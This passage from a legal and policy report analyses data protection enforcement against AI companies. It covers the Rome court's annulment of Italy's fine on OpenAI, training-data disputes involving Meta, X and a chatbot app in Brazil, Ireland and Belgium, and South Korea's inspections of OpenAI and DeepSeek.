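The Garante's classification of the breaches was also open to challenge. It dated the missing information and the missing age checks to 30 November 2022, as if both breaches had begun and ended on launch day. Yet in assessing their seriousness, it wrote that they had lasted until 30 March 2023 and had ended only because of its emergency order. An omission that lasts four months fits the definition of a continuing infringement that the Garante quoted. The Garante could more simply have argued only that the breaches, whatever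 their type, were over before Ireland took the lead.

### Why the court disagreed

Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not examine the rest, as the law firm Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* points out. The other nine included OpenAI's defence on each breach and its objections to the size of the fine. WSGR, a law firm that counts OpenAI as a client, reports a ruling in the company's favour in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The ruling annulled both the fine and the campaign, but only on jurisdictional grounds.

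The Tribunale di Roma held that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully but should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment. The court acknowledged that the EDPB's Opinion is not binding law but treated it as an authoritative guide where the GDPR is silent.

The judge rejected the Garante's reading of paragraph 16 for two reasons. First, the word "mainly" (*principalmente* in the Italian version) rules out the idea that the EDPB meant only continuing and continuous breaches. Second, the EDPB had explained that it singled out these breaches because a company is more likely to open an establishment during a long breach. The judge took this as a remark about how often the problem arises, which left room for the same rule to cover finished breaches if the authority had not yet decided the case.

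She also thought the Garante's test unworkable. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach is finished or continuing, and the answer depends on the facts of the case, so an authority or a reviewing court would have to examine the substance before it could settle who had jurisdiction. The test would also divide one investigation between several authorities, as it had here, when the Garante kept five breaches and sent the sixth to Ireland. She dismissed the argument about the law in force at the time because no law had changed between 2022 and 2024, only OpenAI's circumstances. She noted that other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

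The court has the better reading of the Opinion's conclusions. The EDPB wrote of "every pending proceeding" and of a switch that remains possible until the final decision, and it made no exception for breaches that had ended. But paragraph 16 is less clear than the judgment suggests. There the EDPB wrote that infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time" for a change of establishment to intervene, which seems to be more than a remark about frequency. The EDPB may have had in mind only breaches that were still running when the company moved, and may never have considered one that ended a year before.

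The court's reasoning fits the fifth breach least well. The Garante imposed €5.68 million of the fine because OpenAI had disobeyed an Italian order to inform the Italian public through Italian media. The GDPR lets a national authority act on a breach that substantially affects people only in its own country, and this one may qualify. The judge mentioned that exception but found in a single sentence that none of the exceptions applied, without discussing this breach separately.

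### Whether Ireland could have acted instead

The court assumed that the case belonged in Ireland, which Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) disputes. A lead authority has power over a company because the company has an establishment in its country, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had one. The court explained why the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, but not why Ireland had it. If Ireland has no power over the earlier conduct, no authority in Europe can now punish it, because the court's reasoning also removes jurisdiction from every other country where people used ChatGPT in those months.

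The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing, which the court quoted, supports this worry. Both versions of the definition cover only processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none in November 2022, so on a literal reading its launch was not cross-border processing and Article 56 would not apply. The Garante had conceded this point in its decision by classing the processing as cross-border because it affected people in several countries.

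A fine from Ireland would raise a further difficulty. Under the GDPR's recitals, the authorities should direct a joint decision at the main or single establishment, in this case OpenAI Ireland. That company became responsible for European users' data only in February 2024, eleven months after the Garante's emergency order.

The EDPB's Opinion contains a good reply to Christakis and Monga. It deals expressly with companies that arrive from outside Europe during a case, and it has the new lead authority continue that case with the evidence already collected. This would make little sense if the new authority had to ignore everything before the company's arrival. But the reply is strongest for a breach that continues after the arrival, because the authority can then judge current conduct along with past conduct. For a breach that has ended, the Opinion offers only general wording on pending cases,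 and an opinion cannot create a power that the GDPR does not contain.

The exceptions listed in the judgment suggest one way to close the gap. If Ireland formally declined a case because it lacked power over the earlier conduct, the authority that had sent it could argue that it had regained its own power. Nobody has tested this, because the Garante never sent Ireland the five breaches it considered finished. Christakis and Monga think the reach of Article 56 is unsettled enough for a referral to the EU's Court of Justice, but the Rome judge decided the point herself.

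### If DeepSeek opened an office

Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to show what is at stake. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese company in parallel, and none is the lead authority because DeepSeek has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga imagine that the company sets one up and gets it recognized a month before one of those authorities issues a fine.

Suppose the office is in Dublin, the DPC recognises it on 1 March and the Garante fines DeepSeek on 1 April. On the Rome court's reasoning, a court would annul the fine because the Garante had reached no final decision by 1 March. The Garante and the other authorities would have to hand their cases to the DPC, and what it could do with them would depend on the breach.

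The Garante's January 2025 order, for example, found that DeepSeek had not named an EU representative. That duty applies only to companies without an EU establishment, so the breach would end on the day DeepSeek opened its Irish office, the same day the Garante lost jurisdiction. DeepSeek's failure to answer the Garante's questions in 2025 would also be over. If Christakis and Monga are right, nobody could then fine the company for either breach. Ireland could still act on an English-only privacy policy or poor security for data in China if DeepSeek had not corrected them, because those breaches would be continuing.

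Christakis and Monga conclude that such a move would "dissolve" enforcement. That is too strong for the continuing breaches, which probably matter most to users. Opening an office also has a drawback for the company, because an Irish subsidiary would give the DPC a local entity to fine. The EDPB gave easier enforcement as one of the reasons for its rule.

DeepSeek could not get a European establishment recognised in a month. Its European office would have to make real decisions about users' data, and OpenAI needed almost eleven months to get from registration to recognition. But the Garante took nineteen months to get from its emergency order to a fine, which gives a well-advised company enough time to establish itself first. Luka's claim to a Dutch establishment failed for lack of documents, and after the Rome judgment a company in its position has more reason to prepare them.

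### The other European investigations

Italy was the first EU country to act against ChatGPT in 2023, and authorities in Spain and several German states soon opened investigations. Poland's authority opened one after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography. The French authority received at least five complaints. In April 2024 the campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian authority about inaccurate personal data.

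By March 2026 none of these authorities had published a final decision on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official in one EU country told Christakis that a decision on OpenAI was ready and about to be published, but it never was. The one-stop-shop is at least part of the reason. Several authorities told OpenAI they were sending their files to Ireland, and OpenAI used this as evidence in Rome.

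The authorities had also tried to work together through a ChatGPT taskforce, which the EDPB set up on 13 April 2023, two days after the Garante adopted its conditions for the service's return. The taskforce's report of May 2024 offered only "preliminary views" because the national investigations were still running. Its most concrete advice concerned false statements. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI trains its models to produce likely text, which is not necessarily accurate, but thought users were likely to take the answers as fact. It therefore said that OpenAI should explain how the system generates its answers and how unreliable they can be. The taskforce added that such warnings help to meet the duty of transparency but do not release the company from the separate duty of accuracy.

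In a footnote to the report that also bears on the Rome case, the taskforce wrote that pending proceedings on infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the new lead authority. It did not mention finished infringements, which is close to the position the Garante took six months later. The judge in Rome did not discuss the footnote.

### After the judgment

The Garante could have appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such disputes, and had reason to think an appeal might work. GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* recounts how the same Rome court had annulled the Garante's fine of more than €26 million on the energy company Enel Energia in 2024, ruling that the Garante had missed a deadline for notifying the charges. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling.

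In March 2026 the Garante said that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had read the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. It is unclear whether it then appealed. The Garante has replaced the text of decision no. 755 on its website with a notice that it has "temporarily removed" the document following the judgment. The notice does not mention an appeal.

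Ireland has given no public sign of investigating the launch of ChatGPT. It has pressed other companies over AI training, and the generative AI inquiry that the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in February 2026 concerned sexualised images made with Grok on X. The DPC has dealt with at least one complaint about OpenAI, which was made to the Dutch authority, and that authority involved the DPC as lead authority. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows that the matter ended in a settlement on 9 May 2025. Irish law treats a complaint settled this way as withdrawn, so the DPC closed it without deciding whether OpenAI had breached the GDPR.

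## Stopping the use of personal data for training: Brazil, Ireland and Belgium

The Garante left it to Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data. A company that needs consent can train only on the data of people who agree, whereas one that can rely on legitimate interest can use everyone's data except that of people who object. Meta, X and OpenAI have all relied on legitimate interest. Authorities in Brazil and Ireland had to respond from mid-2024, when Meta and X began or prepared to train on their users' posts. In November 2026, Belgium's authority ruled on a chatbot app's use of conversations.

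### How the test applies to training

The GDPR and Brazil's LGPD set similar tests. Both require a company to have a genuine and lawful purpose, which is rarely the hardest requirement to meet. The Belgian Autorité de protection des données (APD) accepted that a chatbot company has good reason to make its model's replies more coherent and relevant.

The company must also need personal data for that purpose. If it could train equally well on anonymous data, it would fail this step, but anonymity is hard to achieve. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB treated data as anonymous only when the likelihood of reidentifying someone is minimal, according to Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Newsletter (#001/2025) on Privacy and Data Protection* (2025). Models make this harder because they can memorise parts of their training data. According to a note on Grok by Brazil's ANPD (2026), X told the regulator that it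 had safeguards against memorisation and "model inversion", an attack that tries to reconstruct training data from a finished model.

The company must then weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses. Most disputes are about this step, especially what people could reasonably expect when they shared the data. The APD thought people who talk to a chatbot can expect its provider to learn from the conversation. The ANPD thought people who had posted on Meta's platforms to keep in touch with family and friends, sometimes long before, could not expect Meta to train a model on those posts. Safeguards also count, so an opt-out protects people and helps the company defend its legal basis.

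Legitimate interest does not cover sensitive data under either law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains that Article 11 of the LGPD requires consent or one of a few other grounds, such as a legal obligation or the protection of someone's life. The ANPD reasoned that ordinary photos, videos and text can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexual preferences. A company that trains on posts in bulk will therefore collect sensitive data even if it isn't seeking any.

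Article 14 of the LGPD requires that any use of children's data serve the child's "best interest". Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024) interprets the law as also requiring a parent's specific consent. The ANPD is less strict. It lets companies rely on legitimate interest to process children's data, but they must document how they defined the child's best interest, how they weighed it against their own, and why the result does not expose children to excessive risk. A company that wants to train a general-purpose model will struggle to explain how the training benefits the children whose posts it uses.

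People who have never opened an account can still appear in other people's photos and posts. An opt-out helps them least because they have no settings to change. They also know the least about the training, since the company may have no way to contact them.

### Brazil and Meta

Meta changed its privacy policy so that, from 26 June 2024, it could train its generative AI on publicly available content from its users in Brazil. The consumer group Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD that day. It noted that Meta had already suspended the same plan in Europe after the campaign group noyb complained to 11 national authorities and Meta made a commitment to Ireland's DPC. The ANPD formally opened its inspection on its own initiative, though Idec says its complaint led to the order that followed. ANPD (2025) confirms it received the complaint.

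On 2 July, six days after the policy took effect, the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the training clause and stop using personal data for training across all its products. The order also protected non-users (Campos Thomaz Advogados, 2024) and set a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, a day for non-compliance. The board adopted the reasoning of one of its directors, Miriam Wimmer, who found "strong indications" that legitimate interest did not cover the training, because it involved sensitive data and went against people's legitimate expectations (quoted in Data Privacy Brasil, 2024).

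The board also found that Meta had probably broken the law even if it could rely on legitimate interest. Meta had told European users about the change by email and app notification, but in Brazil it had only updated a page in its privacy centre. Brazilians who wanted to refuse had to go through eight steps to reach the form, while Europeans had a simpler route. The ANPD had advised Meta in 2021 to bring its privacy policy into line with the LGPD, which made the omission harder to excuse. The new policy did not explain how training would benefit children or how Meta would reduce the risks to them.

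The comparison with Europe was probably the ANPD's most effective argument, because Meta had just notified users there and could hardly claim that doing so in Brazil was impractical. The finding on legal basis was more open to dispute. The ANPD did not consider whether it mattered if the public data came from Meta's own platforms or from elsewhere on the web, although people's expectations might differ in the two cases.

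BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* reported that Meta called the decision a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Meta also halted the rollout of its AI assistant in Brazil, according to TRPlane, although the ANPD had restricted only training. This put some public pressure on the authority, because Brazilians lost a service that people elsewhere kept. Meta may also have wanted to avoid collecting new conversations while the rules were unclear.

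Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the board refused, following a vote by another director, Joacil Rael. Meta had proposed safeguards but had not given dates for them or shown that any were in place. The board accepted that Meta could not confirm a complete halt within the original five working days and gave it five more to present a compliance plan.

The ANPD accepted Meta's plan on 30 August and lifted the suspension, except for the data of people under 18. The table compares the ANPD's concerns in July with the position after that decision, as the Future of Privacy Forum and Digital Policy Alert describe it.

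| Concern in July | Position from 30 August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Brazilians received no direct notice | Meta notifies users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training starts, and makes its privacy notice and banners more precise |
| Refusing took eight steps | Meta links directly to a shorter objection form, which non-users can also use |
| Training might expose personal details | Meta pseudonymises data before training and adds protection against reidentification |
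| Meta had not justified using children's data | Meta may not train on it, but the ANPD published no details of how Meta would exclude it |
| Legitimate interest might not be a valid basis | Meta keeps relying on it while the inspection continues |
| Posts contain sensitive data | The ANPD left the question to the inspection |
| Meta may have trained on Brazilian data before the order | The ANPD did not address it |

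Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that Meta began sending the notices on 3 September. Under the 30-day rule, it could not resume training before early October, so the order stopped training on Brazilians' data for about three months.

The daily fine can't have had much to do with this result. If Meta had ignored the order until 30 August, it would have owed about 3 million reais (a little over half a million dollars), which it could easily afford. But Brazil has some 102 million active Facebook users, and Meta wanted to run its AI products there without a continuing legal dispute. OpenAI had the same kind of incentive in Italy. The ANPD also gave Meta a clear way to get the restriction lifted.

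The protection for minors may be narrower than it sounds. Digital Policy Alert describes Meta as promising not to train on data from minors' accounts. If Meta applies the promise that way, it could still train on a photo of a child that a parent posts publicly. It could also train on the posts of a twelve-year-old who signed up with a false date of birth, unless it detected the false date. A rule covering every image of a child would require Meta to recognise children in photos that adults post, which would create its own privacy problems.

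The inspection was still open in 2025, when the ANPD used it to settle how outside groups can take part in its cases. Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, had asked to join. The ANPD's staff proposed that such groups should normally make one written submission and see only public documents. Under this proposal, they could argue about the legal basis but not inspect any confidential evidence Meta had supplied about its safeguards.

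### Brazil and X

In July 2024, an X user noticed that the company had opted everyone in to having their posts used to train Grok, a chatbot built by another of Elon Musk's companies. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began investigating that month. In October, X announced a new privacy policy, effective 15 November, that would let it share users' data for AI training. The ANPD told Agência Brasil (2024) that it might take further measures if it found a risk of significant harm. Human Rights Watch reported that the new policy let third parties train their own AI on X's data.

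In December, the ANPD gave X five business days to stop training generative AI on the data of users under 18 and banned it from passing that data to third parties for training. X also had to switch off the data-sharing option in minors' accounts and publish the restriction in its privacy policy or help centre. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data*, whose title names Meta by mistake, dates the order to Friday 13 December. Human Rights Watch and Campos Thomaz Advogados date it to Monday 16 December. Only a weekend separates the two dates, so the ANPD may have signed the order on the Friday and announced it on the Monday.

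X could continue training on adults' data, but it had to describe its use of the data more precisely. Its terms allowed it to use data "for any purpose", and the ANPD told it to delete the phrase because the LGPD requires a company to specify its purposes. The ANPD also asked whether X's balancing test and impact assessment applied to Brazil, since both documents referred only to the EU, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom. Like Meta, X appeared to have done more for its European users than for its Brazilian ones.

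According to Brownpipe's summary of the authority's notice, the ANPD also told X to leave private accounts and private messages out of training. To prove that it had stopped using minors' data, X could submit either technical evidence or a declaration signed by its legal representatives. A declaration is much easier to produce, but it gives the regulator only the company's word. It has some value because a false statement would expose X to further penalties.

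The ANPD acted within a week of Meta's change but took five months to issue an order against X, and that order banned only the use of minors' data for training. By December the regulator had already let Meta train on adults' data with notice and an opt-out, so a complete ban on training by X would have been hard to reconcile with that decision.

Neither case settled the legal question. In January 2026 the ANPD kept its inspection of Grok's training separate from a new inquiry into sexualised images that users made with the chatbot. Its staff observed that the safeguards X had described in the training case covered only text and did little to address the images. The ANPD is also considering general rules. Its *Nota Técnica 12* (2026) describes a 15-question public consultation on AI and personal data that ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

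### Ireland

Ireland's DPC is the lead authority for both Meta and X. In June 2024, without issuing an order, it got Meta to agree to postpone training on Europeans' posts. Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU in May 2025. It notified users and gave them a form to object. The pause lasted about eleven months, compared with about three in Brazil.

Because Meta's pause was informal, the DPC did not have to prove a breach and Meta had no order to appeal against, so the two sides could spend the time discussing safeguards. But the pause produced no ruling on whether legitimate interest covers training on social media posts, whereas the ANPD published reasons that other companies and authorities could use.

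Negotiation did not work as quickly with X, which had already begun using Europeans' posts for Grok. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. X agreed to suspend its use of EU users' data before the court had decided the matter, so the court never ruled on X's legal basis. Human Rights Watch reported that the suspension was in place by September. The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common European position, which led to Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB recommended a careful analysis of the legal basis in each case, with attention to what people expect, which left the DPC and the other national authorities to make those assessments themselves.

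By late 2026 the dispute had moved from public posts to private messages. An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read it, and several companies planned to train their models on what their agents extracted. The DPC intervened, as it had with X's Grok Bot in November, and announced on 4 December that those companies had promised not to train on private communications.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a firmer line on private messages than on public posts. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), it called training on private communications a serious intrusion that "is not compliant with the GDPR". The difference comes from the balancing step. Someone who connects an agent to their inbox has at least made a choice, but the people who write to them have not, and probably do not know the agent exists. An opt-out offered to the account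 holder does not protect those correspondents.

The commitments are weaker on sensitive data. Several of the companies have promised not to train on it, and the DPC is still negotiating with the rest. The DPC did not name the companies or publish the promises, so outsiders cannot check which companies agreed to what.

### Belgium

The Belgian case is the only one of these in which an authority completed the balancing test and accepted the company's argument for part of the data. The APD did not name the app involved, which lets people create their own chatbots. Several people complained that the company had no valid legal basis for using their conversations to train and run these bots.

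The APD divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data. For the ordinary data, it found that the company had a legitimate reason to improve its model, needed the conversations to do so, and had adopted several safeguards for users' rights. It also found that users could reasonably expect this use. For sensitive data, the company needed explicit consent, which it had not obtained. The APD treated a message as sensitive even if the sensitive details had to be inferred from it.

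The APD also criticised how the company had explained its use of both kinds of data. The company corrected its privacy policy on ordinary data during the case, and the APD took this into account when it chose a reprimand and an order to comply. Under the decision, published on 17 November 2026, the company has four months to obtain a valid basis for training on sensitive data and to inform users properly about it. After that it will owe €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches it has not fixed. The parties had 30 days to appeal, so the outcome was not yet final in early December.

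Complying will be difficult because people mix sensitive information with ordinary requests. Someone who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas may mention diabetes in the next sentence. The company could ask every user for explicit consent and train only on the conversations of those who agree. It could also try to detect sensitive passages and remove them before training, but a filter will miss some, and it has to analyse sensitive passages to find them. Asking for consent is legally safer, though the company would probably lose much of the data that the APD has allowed it to use.

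The APD's decision does not automatically help companies that train on social media posts. It relied on users already talking to a chatbot, which makes training easier to foresee. A regulator could consistently accept legitimate interest in that case and reject it for a ten-year-old holiday photo on Facebook. The ANPD's July 2024 reasoning supports that distinction, although its August decision allowed Meta to use such a photo if the person did not object.

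### Whether an opt-out is enough

| Case | How the authority acted | Ordinary data of adults | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Meta | Order with a daily fine | Training stopped in July 2024; allowed from 30 August with notice and an opt-out | No training on minors' data |
| Brazil, X | Order | Training allowed | No training on minors' data |
| Ireland, Meta | Talks | Training paused from June 2024 to May 2025, then allowed with an opt-out | Adults' public posts only |
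| Ireland, X | Court application | Use of EU users' data for Grok suspended in 2024 | None decided by the court |
| Ireland, AI agents | Talks | Opt-out remains available | No training on private messages |
| Belgium, chatbot app | Order with daily penalties | Training allowed | Explicit consent for sensitive data |

In both of its cases, Meta ended up training on the data of adults who had not objected. Critics can fairly argue that months of intervention achieved little. Idec's complaint repeated noyb's main objections in Europe: that Meta could not lawfully rely on legitimate interest, that its purpose was too vague, that its design obstructed people's rights, and that it did not inform them properly. Meta's Brazilian plan addressed the last two. The ANPD postponed its decision on the legal basis and did not say in August whether the purpose was specific enough.

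The critics also have a point that an opt-out works only if people read the notice, understand it and act in time. Meta notified its users, so non-users had access to the form but no particular reason to look for it. An objection made after training does not undo that training. Requiring consent would put the effort on the company, which has more to gain from the training.

People could do very little before the authorities stepped in. Meta had sent Brazilians no message about the change, and those who heard of it some other way had to go through eight steps to object. After August 2024 they had a month's warning, a shorter form and a right to refuse, which also covered people without accounts. In one respect this went further than the text of the LGPD. Article 18 lets people object to processing without consent when the company has broken the law, but Meta let them refuse without proving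 a breach.

If few people opted out, Meta could conclude that most users did not mind, while Idec could conclude that most had not noticed. Deciding between these explanations would require asking a sample of users whether they had seen the notice and understood it.

An opt-out is a reasonable remedy for adults who have an account, receive a clear notice before training starts and can refuse in a few clicks. It is a poor remedy for children, for people who appear in someone else's messages and for anyone whose health or beliefs come up in passing. The authorities seem to have made much the same distinction. Brazil barred training on minors' data, Belgium required explicit consent for sensitive conversations, and Ireland obtained promises not to train on private messages. These limits protect people who never see a notice, but they are harder to verify than an opt-out form, which anyone can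 test. Only a company's own engineers can easily check whether it has kept children's posts or private emails out of a training set.

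## Inspection and negotiated correction: South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) can examine an AI service without waiting for a complaint. If it finds a fault, it recommends a correction, and a company that accepts must carry it out. The PIPC reserves formal investigations and fines for companies that refuse. It has inspected OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and several Korean providers this way. DeepSeek, which told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, accepted the Korean recommendations within days.

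### How an inspection works

The Personal Information Protection Act is older than generative AI, but legislators added its inspection procedure, Article 63-2, only in March 2023. The PIPC's detailed rules for the procedure took effect that October, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2023). Article 63-2 is general data protection law because it applies to anyone who handles personal data.

The PIPC opens an ordinary investigation when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. It can carry out a preliminary inspection without either, when it sees a high risk of a data breach and wants to check for weaknesses in advance. According to Prighter's *Preliminary Fact-Finding Inspections*, an English text of the article, if the PIPC finds a violation, it can draw up a correction plan and recommend it to the company, which has ten days to say whether it accepts.

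A company that accepts the PIPC's advice is legally treated as if it had received a corrective order, so the advice becomes binding. If the company refuses, or accepts and then does not comply, the PIPC may open a formal inspection.

Refusing therefore carries no immediate penalty, and a company accepts mainly because a formal case could end worse for it. The PIPC can impose penalties of up to 3 percent of revenue. Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 「예방 중심 개인정보 관리체계 전환 계획」 발표* (2026) explains that from 11 September 2026 the ceiling is 10 percent when a company deliberately or through gross negligence repeats a violation within three years, or when a serious incident harms at least ten million people.

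The PIPC also makes "improvement recommendations" where it wants a change but the law is unclear. It reserves "correction recommendations" for clear violations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. Only correction recommendations become orders when a company accepts them, and unlike commitments, they rest on a finding that the company broke the law.

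### The fine on OpenAI and the first inspections

The PIPC's first case against ChatGPT was an ordinary investigation. It began in March 2023, after OpenAI disclosed the leak that also led to the Italian order. The leak affected 687 ChatGPT Plus subscribers in South Korea.

The PIPC traced the leak to an unknown bug in open-source software and decided that OpenAI had taken the precautions generally expected. On 27 July 2023 it fined the company only for failing to report the leak within 24 hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The fine was 3.6 million won, or $2,829 according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*. The Garante later fined OpenAI more than a hundred times as much for not reporting the same leak, but the Rome court annulled that fine.

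The Korean sum was small because OpenAI received only a *gwataeryo*, a modest fine that often punishes procedural failures. The law also provides for a *gwajinggeum*, which can reach a percentage of revenue. In one 2025 decision, Apple received a *gwajinggeum* of 2.4 billion won and a *gwataeryo* of 2.2 million won (PIPC, 2025).

The PIPC also found problems with OpenAI's sign-up process and privacy policy. The policy was only in English and did not clearly explain how OpenAI destroyed data or identify a representative in South Korea. OpenAI barred children under 13, but Korean law requires a guardian's consent for anyone under 14. The PIPC recommended improvements, and OpenAI promised to cooperate.

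From November 2023 the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency inspected six companies. MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn. The PIPC adopted its findings on 27 March 2024.

Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?* describes three main problems:

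- Training data could contain resident registration numbers, which identify every South Korean, and credit card numbers. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not do enough to remove them beforehand. The PIPC decided to give providers the addresses of web pages that exposed Koreans' personal details.
- Employees or contractors read some conversations to improve the models, but users could hardly know this. The PIPC asked providers to tell them clearly and to make it easier to delete what they had typed.
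- Services built on the same model had different levels of protection against leaks. The PIPC asked for a process to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly.

The PIPC thought the six companies generally met the Act's basic requirements, so it issued non-binding improvement recommendations. Naver said it would keep working closely with the PIPC. The PIPC had criticised OpenAI in July 2023 for lacking a clear Korean representative, but in September 2026 callers still could not get an answer from the one the company had named.

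A second round in June 2024 covered four companies whose products used AI for particular tasks. SK Telecom's call-summary service kept no access logs for the system that stored transcripts, and the PIPC told it to correct this. DeepL, a translation service, had trained on users' text and let staff review it without clearly saying so. According to Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators*, the PIPC made no recommendation because DeepL fixed the notice during the inspection. Companies therefore have a reason to correct faults while an inspection is under way.

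### DeepSeek leaves the app stores

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January, three days after the Garante wrote to the company, the PIPC sent questions to DeepSeek's headquarters in China. It also began testing what data the service transmitted. On 7 February, the PIPC said that it had not confirmed any specific risk and had not yet opened an official investigation, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*.

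DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched worldwide. By then the PIPC's tests had confirmed some of the problems reported in the press, including flaws in the privacy policy and in the way the app communicated with other companies. The PIPC expected the fixes to take considerable time and advised DeepSeek to suspend the app first. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025) reported that new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

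Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, later stressed that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily. He was legally correct, because Article 64, as quoted in Prighter's *Corrective Measures*, lets the PIPC order a temporary suspension of data processing only when a company violates the Act, and the inspection was just beginning. However, DeepSeek acted on the regulator's advice while facing a possible formal investigation.

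Making the suspension voluntary may also have limited diplomatic friction. When the PIPC announced it, China's foreign ministry urged other countries not to politicise trade and technology. South Korea's foreign ministry said Beijing had made no official complaint, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance*.

The suspension did not affect people who already had the app or used the website. The PIPC advised them not to enter personal information until it had finished its inspection.

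### The April findings

The PIPC adopted its findings on 23 April and published them the next day. The table draws mainly on Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) and Asia Business Daily.

| Finding | What DeepSeek did during the inspection | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent or a notice | Gave the PIPC documents on the transfers | Correction: establish a legal basis for transfers abroad |
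| Sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, one of the Chinese companies | Blocked new transfers | Correction: destroy the prompts already sent |
| Published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English and left out required details | Submitted a Korean version on 28 March | Correction: publish the policy in Korean |
| Gave users no way to keep their prompts out of training | Added an opt-out on 17 March | Improvement: follow the protective measures recommended to AI providers in 2024 |
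| Said it collected no data from children under 14 but did not check ages | Added an age check | Improvement: find and destroy any children's data |
| Had security weaknesses | Fixed several | Improvement: strengthen security across its systems |
| Had no local representative at launch | Named an agent on 10 February | Improvement: appoint a domestic representative |

DeepSeek's privacy policy omitted the transfers of data abroad and listed the collection of "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which the company said had never happened. DeepSeek explained that it had drafted that passage before deciding what to collect. A regulator that read only the policy would not have learned that users' prompts were being sent abroad.

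In February the PIPC said that DeepSeek was sending user data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for reasons it still had to investigate. In April it named the recipient as Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity, that it used the company's services to improve security and the user interface, and that the data would not be used for marketing. The PIPC replied that these purposes did not require the full text of prompts.

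Under Korean law, a company that hires a foreign contractor to process data for it must disclose this in its privacy policy. If the recipient takes on responsibility for the data itself, the company needs a legal basis such as users' consent, as the PIPC explained when it penalised Apple. DeepSeek's account suggested that Volcano Engine was a contractor, which is the less serious case. But DeepSeek had neither disclosed the transfers nor obtained consent, so its account did not excuse it.

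Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the PIPC's estimate that the transfers may have affected around 1.5 million users between 15 January and 15 February. This probably overstates the number of people. The same report gives daily use as about 50,000, and multiplying that by thirty days produces 1.5 million, which would count a daily user thirty times.

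The dates may leave out some transfers. DeepSeek blocked new transfers of prompts on 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia and Korea JoongAng Daily (Asia Business Daily gives 10 March). The download suspension did not stop existing users from entering prompts, so Volcano Engine probably kept receiving them for weeks after 15 February.

### The app returns

The PIPC let DeepSeek decide when to resume downloads. The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April, 72 days after leaving them. According to Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*, DeepSeek had formally accepted the recommendations, so the corrections were now binding, and it had 60 days to report on them.

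DeepSeek's new Korean policy named the four foreign recipients and told users they could refuse the transfers. Users who opted out could also have their prompts deleted. But the PIPC had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine had been deleted, and Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described the acceptance as partial. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the PIPC reported on it in the final of a competition for good administrative practice.

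### Ordering a company to delete a model

Opt-outs and suspensions affect only future training, but the PIPC can also act against a model that a company has already built. Article 64 allows it to suspend processing and to order "other measures necessary" to protect personal information, and on 22 January 2025 it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model.

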